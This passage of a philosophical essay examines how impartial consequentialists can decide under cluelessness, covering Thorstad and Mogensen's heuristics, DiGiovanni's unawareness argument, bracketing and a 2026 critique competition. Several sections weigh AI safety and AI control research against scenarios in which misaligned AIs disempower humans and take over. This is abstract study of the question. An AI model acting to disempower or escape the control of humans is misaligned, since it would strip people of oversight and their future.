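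The estimate's expected squared error is 1,000², or 1,000,000. If the agent ignores the long run, she in effect predicts a long-run difference of zero. That prediction is always wrong by exactly 100, so its squared error is 10,000. Ignoring the long run therefore gives a much smaller predictive error.

But the agent only needs to know which option is better, not by how much. If she goes by the short run, she always picks A, which is better than B by 1 unit on average. A coin would pick A half the time, so she gains 0.5 units over tossing a coin. If she adds the noisy estimate to the short-run difference and follows the total, she picks the better option about 54 per cent of the time. That is only four percentage points better than a coin, but the options typically differ by about 100 units, so she gains about 4 units.

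Ignoring the long run is the better policy if producing the estimate uses up more than about 3.5 units, if the estimate's standard deviation is above about 8,000, if the estimate tends to favor the worse option, or if its bias is large enough. For instance, using an estimate that was always 2,000 units too low for A would gain less than 0.1 units.

Larger long-run effects strengthen the case against the simple rule. When the noise is much larger than the effect, the gain from the estimate is roughly

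0.4 × (long-run difference)² / standard deviation.

If the long-run difference and the noise both grow a thousandfold, choosing by the estimate gains about 4,000 units, while the short-run rule still gains 0.5. So a less-is-more effect in prediction doesn't automatically carry over to choice. It is least likely to when the ignored effects are huge and the estimate carries even a little information about their direction.

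The gain of 0.5 also depends on the long-run effects averaging exactly zero, which Thorstad and Mogensen declined to assume. If A had a 45 per cent chance of being better in the long run, its long-run effects would average −10, and always choosing A would do 4.5 units worse than tossing a coin. At 55 per cent, it would do 5.5 units better. An agent whose representor contains both probabilities can't tell whether the short-run rule is better than tossing a coin. The noisy estimate is no safer for her unless she knows that it is right on average, which she would have to observe long-run outcomes to check.

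A middle way is to keep the estimate but trust it less. By the shrinkage formula from Thorstad's work on cancelling, the agent in the example should divide the estimate by 101, which lowers the expected squared error to about 9,900, slightly below the error from ignoring the long run. If the standard deviation were 8,000 and she discounted the estimate accordingly, she would still gain about 0.65 units.

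Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, found the same pattern in real data. They proved that tallying and take-the-best are equivalent to Bayesian reasoning with infinitely strong prior beliefs. They then tested models ranging from tallying to ordinary regression on the 20 data sets that had been used to show how well heuristics perform. In all 20, the best model was an intermediate one that gave the information less weight without discarding it. They conclude that discarding information is never optimal if computational effort is ignored and the reasoner's prior beliefs suit the environment.

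This weakens the less-is-more defence but not the defence from effort. It also doesn't help the clueless person, who has no well-founded prior to shrink her estimates towards. The version of tallying that Parpart and colleagues modelled even requires her to know whether each clue counts for or against an option. A higher league position clearly counts in a football team's favour, but she doesn't know whether a more productive morning makes the far future better or worse.

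### Possibilities nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni rejects the appeal to bias and variance. In *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a forum post online by early June 2025, he responds briefly to several defences of heuristics, including Thorstad and Mogensen's. He is concerned with what he calls unawareness, where many consequences of our actions have never occurred to us, or have done so only in coarse outline. He thinks the model is then misspecified because it omits possibilities that matter, and that the bias-variance trade-off is irrelevant to this problem.

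The bias-variance formula also holds for misspecified models, whose omissions show up as bias, and most successful heuristics leave out a great deal, so "irrelevant" is too strong. But the formula concerns new cases from the same population as the old ones. If governments ban petrol, a model of how long cars last, based on past cars, will be badly wrong however few variables it uses. The far future may contain changes of this kind that nobody has imagined, and comparing the variance of two models does not show which would lose more accuracy after such a change.

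Defenders of heuristics also point to past success. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, has written that obeying common-sense morality often seems to lead to unexpectedly good outcomes. DiGiovanni replies, much as in *Winning isn't enough*, by asking why local success should carry over to a longtermist scale. Elsewhere he discusses a thought experiment by the essayist Brian Tomasik about an altruist in 1800, who might have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection and wisdom were worth promoting. These look like good choices in hindsight, so perhaps they are still good choices today.

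DiGiovanni accepts this as evidence, but thinks it is weak. Over two centuries on Earth, human welfare depended mainly on economic and social forces and on human biology, so it is unsurprising that peace helped. The welfare of all sentient beings across the far future may depend on different things, such as how space colonisation goes. Counting farmed animals already undermines this evidence, since a stable civilisation also brought factory farming. Whether a strategy succeeded also depends on the goal. Philosophical reflection served medium-term human welfare, but modern philosophy had disastrous consequences by the standards of someone who wanted to save immortal souls.

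DiGiovanni argues that weak evidence for option A does not break a tie, because the options are not tied. If A's expected advantage could already lie well above or well below zero, a little more evidence in its favour will not establish that A is better.

Another argument for simplicity is that every extra step in a chain of reasoning is another chance to be wrong. DiGiovanni takes this argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and finds it the most compelling. Faster economic growth, for example, will probably make people richer and happier in the next few years. Its more remote effects depend on longer arguments, each less likely to be right, so perhaps the direct effects should decide. DiGiovanni agrees that any single remote effect is less likely, but there may be a vast number of them. If 10,000 remote effects each have a 1 per cent chance of occurring, we should expect about 100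 of them to occur. To neglect them, we need a reason to think that they roughly average out or that their total probability is small, and he thinks unawareness undermines both claims.

### What effort can justify

Thorstad and Mogensen can accept much of this criticism. They deny that less is always more, and they argue that when little is at stake, people should often use simple models to save effort, even if the best long-term models reliably beat them. They also see no reason to expect quick, rough allowances for long-run effects to improve a simple model.

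In the invented example, a rough estimate did improve the choice, so Thorstad and Mogensen need rough estimates about getting up to be noisier or more misleading than that one. This is plausible, because a two-minute guess about whether an hour's sleep will delay the settlement of space, and whether a delay would be good, is probably hardly better than a coin flip.

The defence from effort is still incomplete. Making an estimate takes time, and whatever the agent would otherwise have done with that time has long-run effects too, a point Thorstad and Mogensen themselves use against gathering evidence. If EAAL is true, most of the expected downside of thinking longer also lies in the far future. The agent can see that she will be late for work, but she can't see whether being late will make the far future better or worse. To conclude that the extra thought isn't worthwhile, she has to count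 being late and ignore the long-run effects, and the trade-off between accuracy and effort gives an impartial consequentialist no reason to do that.

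## What follows for longtermism and for work on AI risk?

Thorstad and Mogensen's case for ignoring the far future is closer to a defence of longtermism than an argument against it. They conclude that paralysis and demandingness are not decisive objections to EAAL, because they think they can answer both at the level of decision procedures. They let people ignore the long run mainly in small decisions, and they still want the billion-dollar donor to model it in detail.

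Thorstad and Mogensen do not discuss AI risk in the paper, so any lesson about it is an application of their view. Their view implies that a foundation deciding whether to fund AI safety, or a graduate deciding whether to work on it, faces a large decision and should think hard about the long run, but an AI safety researcher does not need to do so for small decisions such as when to answer an email. Since Thorstad and Mogensen expect large decisions to be hard, a donor who finds AI risk bewildering is not necessarily reasoning badly.

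### Comparing AI safety with bed nets

Thorstad and Mogensen's advice not to model the long-run effects of benchmark interventions matters most for choosing between causes. They suspect that these effects may be weaker and harder to predict than those of longtermist interventions. A donor who followed this advice would count the effects of AI safety work on all future generations, but only the effects of bed nets over the next few centuries.

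At GiveWell's estimate of about $4,500 per life, a billion dollars' worth of bed nets saves roughly 220,000 children. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, an AI project that cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ would be worth 100 million lives, or about 450 times as much. But if saving those children also changed the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸, up or down, that side effect would outweigh the children's own lives by the same factor. Nobody can rule this out, and a model that omits the side effect in practice sets it to zero.

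The different treatment might still be reasonable. People who study how AI systems fail have some account of how their work would lower the risk, and nobody has a comparable account of the long-run effects of bed nets. But then the donor is relying on predictability, so she has to hold the AI project to the same standard. If its long-run effects are also too hard to predict, she should leave them out and compare the two projects on their nearer effects. Thorstad later argued in *The scope of longtermism* that long-run effects seldom dominate. That argument makes it safer to ignore the side effects of bed nets, but it doesn't settle whether AI safety is one of the exceptions.

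### Robust satisficing

Two years later, Mogensen and Thorstad returned to large decisions in *Tough enough?* (2022), which lists AI among the threats to humanity's long-term survival. The paper examines robust satisficing, a rule that policy analysts recommend for such problems. The rule is to choose an option that does well enough across a wide range of plausible scenarios.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a method called Robust Decision Making to find such options. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate it with a study by Robalino and Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert used a computer search to pick 1,611 plausible sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate. They then varied the five assumptions that mattered most and measured each policy's regret, meaning how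 far it fell short of the best policy in a given scenario. The combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and the new technologies either brought increasing returns to scale or became better understood as people adopted them.

Thorstad has since argued that methods of this kind are heuristics for institutions, much as the recognition heuristic is one for individuals. They take far more work than a quick decision, but they also spare the user from assigning a probability to every possible future.

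Mogensen and Thorstad worry that the rule may still rely implicitly on probabilities. To say that an option does well in most scenarios, an analyst needs a measure of "most", which looks much like a probability. They think defenders of the rule may be able to answer this worry. A second difficulty is that analysts can test an option only against futures someone has thought of. Options that do well in known scenarios may also be more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones, but Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure they would endorse that argument.

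### The unawareness argument

In a June 2026 post, DiGiovanni starts from those unknown futures and builds an argument with three premises. The normative premise is that an impartial preference is justified only if one has reason to expect that one's idealised self would share it. The conceptual premise is that people have no such reason if they understand the possible consequences too coarsely. A precise expected value would then be arbitrary, and they should not force an informal best guess either. The empirical premise is that people's understanding of the possible consequences of any two actions is that coarse. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial altruistic grounds. Other moral reasons, such as honesty and compassion, still apply.

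DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, defends the empirical premise in two ways. First, the outcomes people do think of are vague. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves 1 per cent for humans. One person might weight these at 80 and 20 per cent and another at 20 and 80, and DiGiovanni sees no principled way to choose between the weightings. Dividing the futures more finely produces many more categories, each still vague.

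Second, nobody has thought of every possible outcome. The possibilities people know about are a biased sample, because their interests, reading and friends influence what occurs to them. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds realises that public sympathy for AIs could help a misaligned AI take over. She should probably become more pessimistic about the effects she hasn't discovered, but it is unclear by how much.

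To compare two actions, DiGiovanni calculates their expected values under every reasonable way of filling in the details. One action is better only if it comes out ahead every time, much as under maximality. He applies this test to AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems in check even if they have bad aims. He considers four possible futures and guesses how much the work would change the probability of each one, and how good each would be:

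| Future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue: AIs disempower humans and settle space | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent: fairly benevolent humans settle space | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent: fairly malevolent humans settle space | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other: anything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The net effect of the work is the sum of each change multiplied by the value of that future. In one scenario, control research makes Rogue 2 percentage points less likely. Benevolent gains 1 point, Other gains 0.9 and Malevolent gains 0.1. Rogue is worth 0.7, Malevolent −0.2 and Other 0. If Benevolent is worth 2, the net effect is

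−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

If Benevolent is worth only 0.2, the net effect is −0.0122. The net effect is zero when Benevolent is worth 1.42, about twice as much as Rogue, because only half of the probability taken from Rogue goes to Benevolent. So someone could be sure that benevolent humans would do better than rogue AIs and still find that the research does harm.

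DiGiovanni gives two more pairs of scenarios. In one pair, the research is slightly good (+0.0005) if it makes Rogue half a point less likely, but bad (−0.0045) if it makes Rogue half a point more likely at the expense of Other, perhaps because AI companies become complacent. In the last pair, Rogue becomes 0.2 points less likely in both scenarios. The net effect is +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to Benevolent, but −0.0003 if most of it goes to Other, for example because the research somehow leads to a catastrophic war.

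Robust satisficing does not solve the donor's problem here. If a regret below 0.006 counts as good enough, doing nothing passes in all six scenarios and control research fails in one. With a stricter limit of 0.005, each option fails in one. DiGiovanni also chose the scenarios to show the sign changing, so counting them gives little evidence about which option is better. Mogensen and Thorstad described this difficulty with "most scenarios".

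DiGiovanni says his numbers are arbitrary, and that this is the point, since nobody has a good reason to narrow the ranges. The example proves that the sign of the answer can change within those ranges. But someone who believes that control research only moves probability from Rogue to Benevolent, and that Benevolent is better, will always get a positive answer. To defend those beliefs, she needs evidence about how AI companies and governments will respond to the research, and about what humans and AIs would each do with the far future. The first kind of evidence seems much easier to get.

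### Replies from longtermists

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill considered imprecise probabilities in a 2021 defence of longtermism, which DiGiovanni quotes. They doubted that any reasonable representor includes even one probability function on which work on AI risk saves only one life per $100,000. DiGiovanni replies that they greatly understate the potential for such work to backfire, and his ranges include harm rather than just a small benefit.

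In 2025, Greaves and MacAskill argued that unawareness is no more fundamental a problem for expected value than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases people lack information about what may happen but can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty, people can at least specify the outcomes they are trading off. Someone betting on a die doesn't know exactly where it will come to rest on the table, but only the number on top affects the bet. An impartial altruist cares about everything that happens to anyone, so a vague description of an outcome leaves out much of what matters.

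The reply from Greaves and MacAskill still has some force, because people often put a value on vague outcomes. An insurer can price "damage to the house" without listing every way a house can be damaged, so vagueness alone does not make an estimate arbitrary. But insurers have records of past claims. The far future is difficult to value because outcomes such as a galactic civilisation are vague and there is also almost no evidence about their average value.

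Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that people also face unprecedented personal choices, with only one chance to get them right. Someone deciding whether to emigrate to America in the 1700s had no precise model of the consequences, but Ngo thinks it would be odd to call every such person clueless. He compares the AI safety movement to a young organism. Some of its actions have succeeded and others have backfired, and what it learns from them may matter more than their direct effects. He thinks the movement could have avoided many of its mistakes with the right ways of deciding without a model, a view similar to Thorstad and Mogensen's.

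DiGiovanni replies that we can't compare options when the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks this happens when we compare them by the impartial good, but not in much simpler problems. Ngo's point about learning does seem to help with part of the AI case. The movement can see whether its warnings make companies more careful or speed up a race between them, and can narrow its estimates accordingly, but it can't observe whether a future run by humans would be better over millions of years than one run by AIs.

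### Bracketing

Thorstad and Mogensen never fully explain why an impartial person may set aside effects that could be enormous. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al., 2025) tries to explain this by developing the common-sense idea that people should base their decisions on the consequences they are *not* clueless about.

Their example is Mogensen's choice between two charities. Donating to bed nets gives a child at risk of malaria a benefit of 10, and donating to Make-A-Wish gives a sick child a benefit of 1. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they do not. The chance that resources run out is 30 per cent if the donor chooses Make-A-Wish, and somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent if she chooses bed nets. (Kollin and colleagues use 30 to 80 per cent, but then bed nets could never be better for future generations, so the donor would not be clueless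 about them.) The expected total is 6 for Make-A-Wish and anywhere from −60 to 30 for bed nets, so neither is better on every probability function. If she sets future generations aside, bed nets are better because their benefit is 10 rather than 1.

The rule has two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor asks which option is better for each beneficiary, drops the beneficiaries for whom she can't tell, and adds up the rest. In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which she can tell which option is better overall, and chooses that option. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version, because the bottom-up one can favour an option that is worse in total however the world turns out. Both versions can rank three options in a circle, which might lead someone to make a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Kollin and colleagues answer this with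 a version designed for sequences of choices.

Bracketing and Thorstad and Mogensen's heuristics give similar advice about the alarm clock but can disagree about the donor's billion dollars. Thorstad and Mogensen want the donor to model the far-future effects of AI safety because the stakes are high. Under bracketing, high stakes make no difference if she is clueless about those effects, and Kollin and colleagues think she usually is. They cite Simon Friederich's warning that attempts to steer the long run may backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals, for example, could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Thorstad and Mogensen use nuclear disarmament as their example of an act with reasonably certain long-run benefits. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits.

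### People alive today

AI safety could be one of those causes, since an AI catastrophe in the next decade would kill people who are alive now. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

A billion dollars' worth of bed nets would save 220,000 children. To match that, the same money spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk by about 0.003 percentage points. This calculation leaves out future generations, so the donor doesn't have to decide whether humans or AIs would make better use of other galaxies.

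She still has to judge whether her money would lower the risk, raise it or do nothing. Even with a reliable estimate of the risk, she would not know how much a billion dollars would change it. She should also count the harms to people alive today, such as medical advances that arrive later if AI development slows down. These questions are hard, but the evidence on them is much better than the evidence about the far future. If an AI project looks good on these grounds, there is a case for funding it even under bracketing, though that case leaves out most of the value that longtermists attribute to the project.

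### The 2026 competition

*Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and constructive responses to it, and offered up to $50,000 for a decisive objection or for a solution as promising as bracketing. The judges, who included Mogensen, awarded smaller prizes, but none of the 76 entries won this one, and it remains open. The other two judges, DiGiovanni and Clifton, had helped to develop both the argument and bracketing, so their remaining unpersuaded is only modest evidence that the argument is sound.

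The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that some impartial preferences remain. Suppose that on one probability function, staying at a fairly responsible AI company is worth 100 and leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development is worth −100. On another, the values are reversed. Doing neither is worth −10 on both. Maximality permits doing neither, because it beats each alternative on one function. But tossing a coin to choose between staying and campaigning has an expected value of 0 on both functions, which is better than doing neither. Aldred and Tremlett report that Clifton found the argument neat but not very persuasive. Being best on a single function is weak support for an action, since the same action may be terrible on another.

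Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed degrees of preference. One of Vinding's formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the charity example, the value of bed nets ranges from −60 to 30, with a midpoint of −15, and the value of Make-A-Wish is fixed at 6. Bed nets score −21/45, or about −0.47, which favours Make-A-Wish. But if the chance of resources running out ranges from 0 to 70 per cent, the value of bed nets ranges from −45 to 60, and they come out slightly ahead with a score of about 0.03. This reversal supports Clifton's objection that the edges of a representor are too fuzzy to give reliable answers.

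The other second-placed essay, by an entrant called Impartial Partially, defended bottom-up bracketing by arguing that reasons to help come from individual people, not from totals. DiGiovanni now views that version more favourably but doubts it will give much guidance. Bed nets, for example, seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody knows how those effects balance.

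Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) came closest to Thorstad and Mogensen and reached the judges' shortlist. Crisford argues that consequentialism may be underspecified even without unawareness, for instance because people don't know which prior probabilities to use, and that an impartial consequentialist may be able to make decisions anyway. He then uses similar ideas to defend a preference for simplicity when there are possibilities nobody has thought of.
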